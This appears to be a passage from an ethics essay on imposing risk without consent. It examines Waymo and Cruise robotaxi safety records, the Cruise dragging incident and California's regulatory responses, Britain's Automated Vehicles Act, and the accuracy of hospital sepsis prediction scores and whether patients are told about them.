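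Waymo accepts that it has too few miles to judge deaths separately, so it reports them together with serious injuries. By its count, it had about three crashes in that combined category where human drivers would have had 58. It also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. Both results make it likely that the software reduces deaths. But the simulation covers only deaths that human drivers caused, so it provides little evidence about whether the software might kill people in new ways.

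### The argument from lower risk

Human drivers already impose risk on a pedestrian in Santa Monica without her consent. Defenders of robotaxis can argue that if robotaxis replace some of those drivers and her own chance of injury falls, she has less to complain about than before, and it's hard to see what her permission would add.

Her refusal would also affect her neighbours. If she could keep robotaxis off her street, they would still face human drivers, who are more dangerous, and they never agreed to that risk either. Waymo cites a RAND Corporation study that modelled early deployment of cars only slightly safer than human drivers and found that it would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state highway safety officials, complains in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people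 expect these cars to be flawless but tolerate the record of human drivers.

This is a good argument, especially against giving each bystander a veto, and the injury figures support its main factual premise. Lower risk doesn't always remove the need for consent, and the argument doesn't assume that it does. A surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, even if the operation would probably save his life. But surgery invades the patient's body, whereas a robotaxi that drives past a pedestrian only takes the place of another car.

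A lower crash rate per mile, however, reduces a pedestrian's risk only if robotaxis replace human driving. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports that accidents involving Waymos in Los Angeles tripled last year as the fleet grew, even though the rate per mile is falling. How much extra driving would cause a net increase in crashes depends on what the trips replace, so Waymo is wrong to say that its cars would have to increase total driving by more than 80 per cent. With 82 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile, a robotaxi could drive more than five miles for every human mile it replaced before injury crashes rose. If its passenger would otherwise have walked or taken a bus that still runs, every mile adds some risk.

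The other qualification is that the baseline, average human driving, includes drunk, speeding and distracted driving, which the law forbids because pedestrians are entitled not to face it. A company that beats this average has reduced the harm on the road, which is valuable, but it has not shown that it gives pedestrians the care they are owed. The fair comparison for that is a careful, lawful driver, and the 14 mph figure does not establish whether Waymo's car met that standard in Santa Monica.

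### Who gains and who bears the risk

Philosophers of risk imposition ask when one person may expose another to a chance of harm. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asked how small that chance must be before imposing it no longer violates the other person's rights, and he found no obvious answer. If every risk violates somebody's rights, nobody may drive. But if any risk is allowed as long as victims are compensated afterwards, people will live in fear of harm, and those who are frightened but never hurt will receive nothing.

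In a 2003 article on criteria for accepting risk, Sven Ove Hansson proposes that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, but that this right can be overridden. He considers it acceptable to expose someone to a risk if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Ordinary traffic roughly meets this condition, since most people endangered by cars also use cars, buses or deliveries.

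Robotaxis fit less neatly, because the passenger gets a ride and the company gets the fare, while a child on foot may get neither. She benefits if the streets become safer, and the pedestrian figures suggest that she would. But on Hansson's view, even if total risk has fallen, one must also check that she herself is better off and doesn't bear an unfair share of the risk that remains.

Waymo's own figures show 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than expected of human drivers, but only 48 per cent fewer rear-end injury crashes. Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of those expected of human drivers. Jang found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, other vehicles hit the robotaxi about eight times as often as it hit them. So people driving behind a robotaxi probably gain less than people crossing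 in front of it. On these figures they still gain, so the unevenness alone gives them only a modest complaint.

Madeleine Hayenhjelm and Jonathan Wolff reviewed the main theories of risk imposition in 2012 and found serious difficulties with each. Requiring everyone's consent would paralyse ordinary life. Adding up costs and benefits permits almost any distribution of them, even one where the same people always lose.

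### Ten injuries, then four

In an invented example, a town has 100,000 pedestrians, and human drivers injure ten of them a year. Robotaxis then replace all the human drivers, and the number falls to four. Three of the four would have been hurt anyway. The fourth, Ana, would have been safe with human drivers, because she was hurt by a mistake that a person wouldn't have made. Robotaxis have therefore spared seven people and added one new victim.

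A utilitarian, who judges policies by their total effect on wellbeing, approves of the change because six fewer people are hurt each year and Ana's injury counts the same as anyone else's. But she should also consider other options, so a company can't satisfy her just by showing that its robotaxis are safer than human drivers. If slowing down near schools would cut the four injuries to two and add a few seconds to each trip, she should want that too.

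A contractualist asks whether anyone could reasonably reject the policy, considering each person's objection separately rather than adding them up. Judged before anyone is hurt, the policy lowers Ana's yearly risk from one in 10,000 to one in 25,000, as it does everyone's, so she seems to have no good reason to object. This is the most persuasive version of the argument from lower risk. Some contractualists hold that we should look instead at the people who actually end up injured. On that view Ana has a serious complaint, but each of the seven people spared would have had an equally serious complaint against keeping human drivers.

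The contractualist's answer changes if the new injuries fall on a particular group. Suppose the software has trouble recognising wheelchairs, and each year's new victim is one of the town's 500 wheelchair users. Their risk was one in 10,000 and is now at least one in 500, about twenty times as high. They could reasonably reject the policy even though the town's total has fallen, at least if the company could fix the software or keep its cars away at a reasonable cost. The pattern would not show up in a town-wide average, so somebody would have to collect the figures for wheelchair users separately. Even then, with one injury a year, it could take several years to notice.

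A rights theorist objects to using the seven to justify what happened to Ana, because they are different people and their good luck doesn't make up for her injury. The theorist also cares who causes the harm. Human drivers would have injured the seven, while the company's car injured Ana. But a right against all risk would forbid human driving too, so most rights theorists need to limit that right. They might say that the company wronged Ana if it failed to take reasonable care, or that it may impose the risk only if it compensates her.

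All three can accept robotaxis without every pedestrian's consent, but none treats a lower total risk as enough if a cheap precaution would have protected Ana.

The girl in Santa Monica could be in the same position as the three or as Ana. If the alternative was Waymo's hypothetical attentive driver, travelling at 17 mph, the robotaxi spared her a worse injury. If it was a driver who had slowed to 12 mph, she may have been hurt because a robotaxi was on the street. Nobody can observe which driver would have been there instead, for her or for most other victims.

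### Paying without proof of fault

Under ordinary negligence law, an injured pedestrian has to show that somebody failed to take reasonable care. In a suit against a robotaxi company, this could mean a long argument between experts over how a careful driver would have behaved, with the company holding most of the evidence. A no-fault scheme would pay her once she showed that the car had injured her, without requiring her to prove that the software was defective or that a human driver would have avoided hitting her.

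The United States does something similar for vaccines, which also prevent many injuries and cause a few. Since 1988, a federal programme funded by a small tax on each dose has compensated people for certain vaccine injuries without requiring proof of fault. A robotaxi scheme could charge by the mile. At Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, a levy of ten cents a mile would raise about $150,000 per injury crash. That wouldn't cover a lifetime of care for someone with a serious brain injury, but most injuries are much less severe.

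This would answer a large part of Ana's complaint. The people who gain from robotaxis, rather than Ana, would bear the cost of her injury. The company would also have a reason to prevent crashes, including those a court would not have blamed on its carelessness.

Some of the complaint would remain. Money can't compensate someone who is dead, and Nozick's point about fear applies to parents whose children are never hit. Nozick also noticed that full compensation only returns the victim to where she was, so whoever took the risk keeps all the profit from it. People who sell voluntarily can usually bargain for a share of the gain, but Ana had no chance to do so.

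Compensation also comes too late to influence how the cars drive. A company might find it cheaper to pay for an occasional injury than to slow every car near every school. Even if the family in Santa Monica received a generous payment, the next Waymo could still come up 24th Street at 17 mph during drop-off unless a public authority required it to go slower. The vaccine comparison is imperfect because a doctor normally asks the patient before giving the injection.

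## California and Britain: public authorities that decide for road users

A pedestrian cannot bargain with Waymo over how fast its cars pass her daughter's school, but a public authority can set the speed and take the cars off the road if they exceed it. Collective authorisation is therefore the obvious substitute for asking people one at a time. Some authorities have a much better claim than others to decide for the people on the street, though. Four tests, adapted from individual consent, help to tell them apart:

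1. **Accountability.** The people exposed to the risk can remove the decision-makers or make them justify themselves, much as someone who decides for an unconscious patient has to act on her behalf.
2. **Truthful information.** The authority knows what matters to the decision, including what the company would rather not mention.
3. **Conditions.** The authority can permit some uses and forbid others, as a patient can accept an operation but refuse a blood transfusion.
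4. **Withdrawal.** The authority can take its permission back, as a patient can leave a drug trial.

An authority that fails one of these tests may still have acted legally, but its permission is a worse substitute for the consent of pedestrians, who were never asked.

### The vote of August 2023

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a driverless car may use public roads, and the state's Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may charge passengers to ride in it. On 10 August 2023 the commission voted 3 to 1 to let Waymo and General Motors' subsidiary Cruise charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour.

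San Francisco's transport agencies and fire department had objected. The fire department had logged 55 incidents that year in which robotaxis got in the way of its crews. But the city had no veto, and its voters had little influence over the commissioners, whom the state's governor appoints. One of the three who voted in favour, John Reynolds, had been a lawyer at Cruise. He acknowledged that the commission did not yet have the data to compare robotaxis with human drivers, but said he believed in thePotential of robotaxis to make roads safer.

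Project Syndicate's *Self-Driving Cars and AI Ethics* describes a car that, in the first week, drove past traffic cones and workers with flags into a construction zone and got stuck in wet concrete. After a Cruise car collided with a fire engine that week, the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed.

The commission treated Los Angeles much the same way in March 2024, when it allowed Waymo to expand there and drive at up to 65 mph. According to The Verge's *California gives Waymo the green light to expand robotaxi operations*, the city's transport department asked for a hearing on disputed facts, and the commission refused because the department had not identified any that a hearing would resolve. The city also asked the commission to wait for the outcome of a bill that would have given cities more power over robotaxis. The commission declined, and the bill did not pass.

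### The Cruise crash

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing against the light and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The driver fled. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car began to pull over out of traffic, as Cruise had designed it to do after a side impact. The woman was still underneath, and the car dragged her about 20 feet before stopping on top of her. She survived with serious injuries.

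Cruise briefed the DMV and other officials the next day. Its staff played a video of the crash but did not mention the dragging, although many people at the company already knew about it. The DMV later said the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, while Cruise said it had played the whole recording. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, concluded in January 2024 that a poor internet connection had probably kept some officials from seeing the end of the video clearly, and that the staff had chosen to rely on the video instead of describing the dragging. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials, and did not find that the staff had set out to deceive regulators. Cruise's first written report to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

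The DMV obtained the full video about ten days after the briefing and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. A California State Assembly paper confirms that the suspension covered both the company's deployment permit and its permit to test without a human driver.

Cruise's later fines totaled about $2.1 million, a small sum for a company on which General Motors had spent more than $10 billion. Cruise paid $112,500 to the state commission and $1.5 million to NHTSA. In November 2024 it also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, and agreed to a criminal fine of $500,000. Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more than the fines did, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024.

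### What the omission did to the permission

The DMV had issued Cruise's permits before the crash, so the omission affected only its decision to let them stand. Suppose researchers running a drug trial discover a serious side effect and don't tell a patient who has already joined. Her signed consent form no longer shows that she accepts the risk she is now running. Likewise, Cruise's permits remained legally valid for three weeks after the crash, but for the first part of that time the DMV had not knowingly accepted the risk that the cars might drive off with somebody underneath.

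The dragging was the missing fact, and it was also the most important one. An official who knew only about the first impact could reasonably have concluded that a human driver had caused the crash and that the robotaxi had responded as well as it could. But the robotaxi itself caused the dragging, and any other Cruise car might have done the same. If companies owed regulators the same disclosure that doctors owe patients under the reasonable-patient standard, Cruise would certainly have had to mention the dragging.

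When a company misleads a regulator, everyone the regulator protects is exposed, not just one person as when a patient is misled. But a regulator has engineers and legal powers that a patient lacks, so it need not depend on a company's presentation. If the DMV had automatically required the complete recording and sensor data after every injury, what Cruise's staff chose to say would have mattered much less.

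### Closed lanes

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025. Its cars have since driven repeatedly into lanes that road crews had closed. The sequence below comes from Waymo's recall report to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), and two news reports, Kelety's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) and Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

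| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents in Phoenix, Waymos pass ramp closure signs and enter planned construction zones. The company restricts freeway driving until it has made changes. |
| 18 May | Seven Waymos drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The company restricts freeway driving again. |
| June | Waymo decides to recall 3,871 cars, updates their software and begins returning to freeways on the 25th. |
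| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more closed-lane incidents occur. On 5 November three Waymos enter a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. |
| 6 November | A Waymo tries to get past highway patrol cars that are holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. |
| 9 November | Three more Waymos enter lanes that crews have closed with cones. |
| 11 November | The DMV bars Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways. |

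In May the cars had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The June update was meant to correct both faults and to slow a car when it detected that it might be in such a zone. Waymo made another change on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to its later recall filing (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). The next three incidents happened three days later.

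The DMV concluded that the cars "pose an imminent hazard to public safety". According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the agency noted that the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after corrective actions. Waymo's June filing describes restrictions that the company placed on itself. The DMV's new restriction has no end date. Waymo must show that its driverless cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations before the DMV decides whether they may return to freeways. Waymo can still test on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel.

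Waymo went further than the order required and also suspended freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. It said that the encounters on Route 101 involved no collisions or injuries and, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026), called the episodes "largely isolated". That description is hard to accept because there were eleven closed-lane incidents in forty days, after a recall intended to prevent them. Waymo's injury record on surface streets does not resolve the DMV's concerns either.

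On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, each covering 4,488 cars, one over closed lanes and the other over police officers directing traffic by hand. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the second recall came after a collision in which a Waymo had followed an officer's directions until something blocked its view of him. Waymo had finished updating its cars for that fault by 6 November. At the end of the month it still had no permanent remedy for the closed-lane fault, so its cars were staying off freeways.

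### People who work on the road

Road workers are bystanders who cannot avoid robotaxis, because they work in the street. They rely largely on cones, signs and the expectation that drivers will respect them. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports warnings from transport unions and road workers' associations that crews often prevent accidents by making eye contact with drivers, which they can't do when a car has no driver.

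The speeds make the lack of injuries less reassuring. A car at 65 mph has almost fifteen times the kinetic energy it has at 17 mph, the speed of the Waymo in Santa Monica before it braked. Because the whole fleet has in effect one driver, the cars tend to make the same mistake together, so a crew that has just jumped clear of one car may have to deal with another. Seven cars made the mistake on one day in May, and three did on each of two days in November.

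Road workers who took the job before robotaxis used freeways did not agree to work near cars that may treat their cones as a gap to drive through. They accepted the ordinary dangers of traffic, and their unions can bargain over pay and precautions, but with their employers, not with Waymo. Human drivers also endanger them. About 900 people a year die in crashes in American work zones, although most are motorists. A fair comparison between robotaxis and human drivers would need the rate at which human drivers enter closed lanes, which Waymo has not published.

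Passengers had no more control than the workers. In May, a Waymo carrying Elliot Slade and his fiancée sped up through a construction zone with police behind it. Slade told CBS News that he thought they were going to die. Waymo's terms had warned him of inconvenience or discomfort.

### How California did on the four tests

California's order did well on information, conditions and withdrawal. The DMV didn't depend on Waymo to find out about the Interstate 280 incident, because highway patrol officers were there. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), a secondary account, reports that a video of the incident drew more than 3.3 million views. The order removed the cars from the roads where they had failed and left them on surface streets. It came six days after the Burlingame incident. In Austin, no authority ordered a halt even after the school district asked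 Waymo for one.

The DMV could be this precise partly because rules it adopted in April 2026 let it place targeted restrictions on a fleet. In 2023, it had relied on Cruise to agree to a smaller fleet. Police can now cite a company for its cars' traffic violations. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* reports that emergency officials can also order a company's cars to leave or avoid an area within two minutes. According to Automotive Fleet, the rules also set new standards for remote workers and data reporting.

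Accountability remains the weakest point. The DMV took written comments on its draft rules for about six weeks in 2025 and held a hearing in San Francisco. California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* lists the groups represented there as manufacturers, technology companies, privacy and consumer advocates, and local transport agencies. The list does not mention road workers. The Teamsters (2026), a union whose members include truck drivers, are suing to overturn the part of the rules that allows tests of heavy driverless trucks. They argue that such a decision needs more public input. The union's interest in protecting jobs does not make its argument about procedure wrong.

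The DMV issued the freeway order on 11 November but didn't confirm it until 17 November, after a newspaper had reported it. Waymo had already stopped its freeway rides, so the delay probably endangered nobody, but people couldn't hold the DMV to account for the order until they knew about it.

Withdrawing permission may become harder with time. Smith and Wansley argue that regulators have a short period to impose rules on robotaxis before the industry becomes popular and politically entrenched. Waymo now provides over half a million trips a week. Taking its cars off freeways inconveniences some passengers, but a future governor may hesitate to take the cars off every street because all of Waymo's passengers would lose the service.

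### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain passed the Automated Vehicles Act in 2024, before it had robotaxis to regulate. The Act requires ministers to publish safety principles meant to ensure that self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that the roads are safer with these vehicles than without them.

The first aim is stricter than beating the average driver. It resembles the British legal test for careless driving, which compares a person's driving with that of a competent and careful driver. In a case like Santa Monica, it would cover the car's speed past the school as well as its braking. The second aim concerns total crashes, so those on extra trips made only because robotaxis are available should be included.

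The Act also requires every authorised vehicle to have an authorised self-driving entity, typically the manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how the vehicle drives. If the car can travel without anyone on board who is ready to take over, a licensed operator must oversee the journey and deal with problems such as breakdowns. Regulators can fine either company and suspend or withdraw its authorisation or licence.

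Some authorised cars will have a person in the driving seat, whom the Act calls the user-in-charge. While the car is driving itself, she is immune from prosecution for the way it drives. She keeps other duties, such as insuring the car, and must take over if it gives her a proper warning. The immunity makes it harder to turn her into a moral crumple zone. It would not have helped the safety operator in Tempe, because it applies only to authorised vehicles and hers was a test car.

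An injured pedestrian would find it easier to get compensation in Britain than in most of the United States. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays if a listed self-driving car causes an accident while driving itself, and the victim does not have to prove that the software was defective. The insurer can pay the victim less if she was partly to blame, and it can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

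The Act covers the kind of omission Cruise made. A company commits an offence if it gives the authorities false or misleading safety information or withholds information it was required to provide, and the offence is more serious if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. A named individual at the company can also be prosecuted. This gives at least one person a strong reason to understand the car and her responsibility for it, as the tracing condition requires.

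### London's consent

Ministers can issue permits for automated passenger services, but if a service resembles a taxi or minicab, they need the consent of every licensing authority in whose area it will run. In London that is Transport for London, which answers to an elected mayor. San Francisco would have had a veto under such a law in August 2023. Ministers must also consult the emergency services and traffic authorities that a service is likely to affect.

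The veto applies only to taxi-like services, not to self-driving cars that people own or to ordinary testing. A company may test a self-driving car on British roads without a special permit as long as a safety driver is ready to take over and the car is otherwise legal. In a non-binding code of practice, the government asks companies to talk to local authorities first. Londoners can therefore encounter test cars that Transport for London never approved, much as people in Tempe encountered Uber's.

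In June 2025 the government brought forward small commercial pilots without a safety driver to spring 2026 and delayed full implementation of the Act to the second half of 2027. Wayve, a British company, announced a London pilot with Uber, and Waymo announced its own plans that October. In January 2026 Waymo was preparing in London with specialists behind the wheel and hoped to carry passengers as early as September. Under this timetable, the first passengers would ride before the authorisation system was in force, so the pilots' permits and Transport for London's consent would have to provide much of the protection that the Act promises later.

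### Local vetoes or uniform rules

The case for deciding nationally, or at least statewide, is that the main safety question is the same everywhere. Software that can't recognise a coned-off lane in Burlingame won't recognise one in Los Angeles, and few cities employ engineers who could find the fault. A city might also refuse robotaxis to protect its taxi drivers, even though blind residents want to use them to travel alone. And if robotaxis do injure fewer people than human drivers, every local refusal leads to avoidable injuries, though no one can identify which people would have been spared.

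Local authorities have different information from state agencies. San Francisco's firefighters knew how often robotaxis got in their way, and Austin's school district had videos from its buses. A state agency is not obviously better placed than a local authority to decide whether a car should pass a particular school at 8:30 in the morning, which is a separate question from whether the car's software works.

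Companies object that they would have to follow different rules in different cities. This is a smaller problem for robotaxis than it would be for human drivers, who can't memorise a new set of rules at every city boundary. Smith and Wansley point out that a fleet owner can comply with complicated rules more easily than millions of individual drivers can. A company that can clear its cars out of an emergency zone in two minutes can also keep them away from school buses at certain hours.

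A state or national authority should probably decide whether the cars are safe enough, and local authorities should have a say over where and when they run. A city could impose a short restriction if it published its evidence, and the company could appeal to the state, which would have to give reasons for lifting it. The state could then overrule a city that was only protecting its taxi trade. Britain's consent requirement is stronger because it lets an authority keep a taxi-like service out altogether. This power is easier to defend during a pilot, when nobody yet depends on the service, than it will be once thousands of people use it to get to work.

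### What residents think

Living with robotaxis seems to have reassured people about them. In San Francisco, about two-thirds of voters supported allowing them in July 2025, up from fewer than half in 2023, according to GrowSF, a political group in the city. Americans in general were more wary. In a national survey by the motoring organisation AAA early in 2025, about six in ten drivers said they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car. The two surveys used different questions, so the gap between them doesn't measure the effect of familiarity.

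This makes the commission's 2023 vote look better, at least as a guess about what residents would come to accept, but it doesn't make up for the city's lack of power at the time. Later approval doesn't replace a proper decision, just as a patient's gratitude doesn't replace asking her before the operation. The poll also came before the freeway incidents of 2026, and a sample of San Francisco voters leaves out children, visitors and road workers who live in other counties.

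## Hospital risk scores: patients who are not told

Hospital staff don't usually tell patients about the software that scores their risk of becoming seriously ill. The best-studied scores predict sepsis, in which a severe reaction to an infection damages the organs. Others predict deterioration in general, including events such as a transfer to intensive care, and work in much the same way.

About one in three people who die in American hospitals have sepsis, and staff are often unsure whether a patient is developing it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4 per cent increase in mortality. A good early warning could therefore save many lives.

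### How a score becomes an alert

The most widely used sepsis score comes from Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software. Every 15 minutes, the software calculates a score from 0 to 100 for each adult in the hospital. The second version, released in 2022, uses the patient's age, diagnoses, test results, vital signs, drugs, procedures and nursing assessments. Staff need a threshold to interpret the score, because a score of 60 does not mean a 60 per cent chance of sepsis.

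The hospital sets that threshold. When a patient's score passes it, the software alerts a nurse or doctor, who is supposed to examine the patient. If the clinician suspects sepsis, the usual next steps are blood cultures, a test for lactate (a sign that organs are short of oxygen) and often antibiotics before the results arrive. If the score stays below the threshold, the software sends no alert.

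A lower threshold catches more cases but produces more false alerts. Whoever sets the threshold decides how many unnecessary checks one earlier diagnosis is worth, without asking the patients affected.

### Eighty-eight false alerts in a hundred

Hundreds of American hospitals were using the first version of Epic's sepsis score before outsiders had tested it adequately. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked it against the records of 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine, who had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays.

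The score flagged 6,971 hospital stays but missed 1,709 sepsis cases, 67 per cent of the total. Given one stay with sepsis and one without, it ranked the sepsis case higher 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. Epic had reported 76 to 83 per cent.

Part of the gap came from how Epic built the model. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model could therefore do well by recognising patients staff already suspected of having sepsis. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that the model's accuracy fell from 87 to 53 per cent when researchers used only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

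A test's positive predictive value is the share of its alarms that are correct. At Michigan it was 12 per cent, so of every 100 patients the score flagged, 88 did not have sepsis. Based on figures from Wong, Otles and colleagues, nine or ten of the other 12 received antibiotics in good time anyway, which leaves two or three in every 100 flagged patients whom the alert might have helped.

If each check took ten minutes, staff would spend almost 15 hours on the 88 patients without sepsis. The checks could still be worthwhile for the two or three, but only if staff keep doing them. Staff at one health system acknowledged just 13 per cent of the alerts in 2023.

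A nurse who gets these alerts has full authority to act on them, but she has little reason to, because 88 in 100 are false. She can check an alert independently by examining the patient, but she has to go to the bedside, and each false alert makes the next trip seem less worthwhile.

A missing alert is harder to disagree with than an alert, because it doesn't prompt anyone to look. At Michigan, 5.4 per cent of the stays that the score did not flag involved sepsis, compared with 6.6 per cent of all stays, so a missing alert gave almost no reassurance. A nurse who let the missing alert outweigh a patient's fever and confusion would be showing automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

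### What newer versions and studies show

The second version of Epic's sepsis model outperformed the first in all four American health systems studied in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), which covered 227,091 hospital visits. Each system had tuned the new version to its own past patients. It ranked a sepsis case above a non-sepsis case 82 to 92 per cent of the time, depending on the system. When it was right, it typically gave 1.4 to 7.1 hours' warning before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis.

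When the researchers set each system's threshold to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, 74 to 87 of every 100 flagged patients still did not have sepsis. The threshold was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a score of 20 would set off an alert at Michigan but not at Emory.

Epic also advises against relying on scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available. This rule excluded 30 per cent of Michigan's sepsis cases from the study. If the score caught 60 per cent of the rest, it gave a usable warning in only about 42 per cent of all cases there. (Staff may well have recognised many of the excluded patients without help, since they were already very ill on arrival.)

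Dutta and colleagues ran the second version in nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system, storing the scores without showing them to clinicians. At a threshold that caught 82 per cent of sepsis cases, the alarm was false for about 89 of every 100 flagged patients. Ethics boards waived consent for these studies on the ground that the research posed minimal risk, so the patients didn't agree to take part.

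The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University with nurses and intensive care doctors, has better evidence of benefit. A 2022 study followed 590,736 patients monitored by TREWS in five hospitals. It focused on 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. Once the study adjusted for how ill patients were, those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours were less likely to die in hospital than the rest of this group.

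The study compared quick responses with slow ones, not hospitals with and without TREWS. A ward with enough nurses might confirm alerts sooner and also give better care in other ways. Clinicians did use the system, entering an evaluation for 89 per cent of its 31,591 alerts and confirming sepsis in 38 per cent of those they evaluated, according to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*. At clinicians' request, one version alerted only after a sign of organ dysfunction, although waiting shortens the warning time.

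| Study | Score | Sepsis cases flagged | False alerts per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong, Otles and colleagues | Epic, version 1 | 33% | 88 |
| Wong, Currey and colleagues | Epic, version 2 | 60%, by design | 74 to 87 |
| Dutta and colleagues | Epic, version 2 | 82% | 89 |
| *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* | TREWS | 82% | 62, by clinicians' own judgment |

The definition of sepsis differs between rows, so the systems can't be ranked precisely. Few studies have measured whether any such score helps patients. Only three of the eleven studies in *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a review of emergency care, looked at results in practice. In one of them, a randomised trial in Thailand, 68 per cent of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour of arriving when staff had the alerts, compared with about 60 per cent under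 usual care.

### What American consent law covers

*Leveraging law and ethics to promote safe and reliable AI/ML in healthcare* explains that American states are split between the professional and the reasonable-patient standards of disclosure. In the *Georgetown Law Journal*, the law professor I. Glenn Cohen examined what consent law requires doctors to say about AI and concluded that they would generally not be liable for failing to say that software helped them reach a recommendation. He thought courts might decide otherwise if the patient asked, the software played an outsized part in the decision, or its purpose was to cut costs.

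Cohen compares the software with the other influences on a doctor's advice, including "vague memories from a medical school lecture" and how the doctor's last thirty patients fared. Nobody expects doctors to list these for patients. Unlike a doctor's memories, though, a sepsis score can determine which patient a nurse sees first, and a hospital can measure how often the score is wrong.

His analysis also assumes that there is a recommendation. If a high score leads a doctor to propose antibiotics, she can explain them and the patient can accept or refuse. If the score is wrongly low, nobody proposes anything, so the patient has no decision to make and informed consent does not apply. Consent law is therefore least able to address missed cases of sepsis, which are more dangerous than false alarms.

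### The case against a duty to tell

*Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (Mello, Char and Xu, 2025) collects recent American surveys in which 63 per cent of respondents said it was "very true" that they would want to be notified about the use of AI in their care. Sixty per cent of adults said they would be uncomfortable with their doctor relying on AI. Only a third trusted health systems to use it responsibly, and 70 to 80 per cent had low expectations that it would improve important aspects of their care.

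These answers are about AI in general. Someone who dislikes doctors relying on it may not mind a program that sends a nurse to check on her. A sepsis patient might also want to be told about the program without wanting to be asked for permission.

In *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, Hatherley (2024) argues that doctors do nothing wrong if they don't mention software that only supports their decisions. He doubts that surveys can show otherwise, and gives the example of a homophobic society, where many patients might change their minds about treatment on learning that their doctor was gay, but the doctor would still have no obligation to tell them.

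Other writers want disclosure because the software carries risks, such as working poorly in a new hospital or for some ethnic groups. Hatherley replies that a hospital should fix such a system, restrict it or not use it. He also sees a double standard, since doctors have biases too and don't warn patients about them. Software can also embed values that a patient may not share, as when IBM's Watson for Oncology favoured longer life over better quality of life. Hatherley says that textbooks embed values too, and that a doctor who knows about the bias can still discuss the options with her patient.

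His most important worry is that hospitals and developers would use disclosure to escape blame, by saying that they did their duty to a patient once she had been told about a risky system. Spector-Bagdady and London (2025), in *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, similarly want to separate respect for patients' autonomy from whether a system benefits patients and treats them fairly.

The worry about blame is a good reason not to treat disclosure as a substitute for testing. But Hatherley's advice to fix or withdraw unreliable systems works only if hospitals follow it. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version of Epic's score. His example of the gay doctor is also a poor match, because a doctor's sexuality is private, while how a hospital decides whom to check is part of its service. In a democracy, voters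 may also reasonably require disclosure even if doctors who stay silent do nothing wrong.

*AI-Enhanced Healthcare* offers another reply, based on honesty. A fact that most patients would ignore may matter a great deal to one patient, and she may not ask about AI because it has never occurred to her that the hospital uses it. Cohen's exception for patients who ask therefore mainly protects those who already suspect that the hospital does.

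### Matching notice to what patients can do

Mello, Char and Xu propose scaling notice and consent to the risk a tool poses and to what patients can do with the information. A sepsis score poses a serious risk if it fails, but a patient can do little if told only that it exists. Switching it off for her would remove a possible warning without benefiting her. On this approach, the case for asking her permission is weak, and the case for notifying her depends on what the notice contains.

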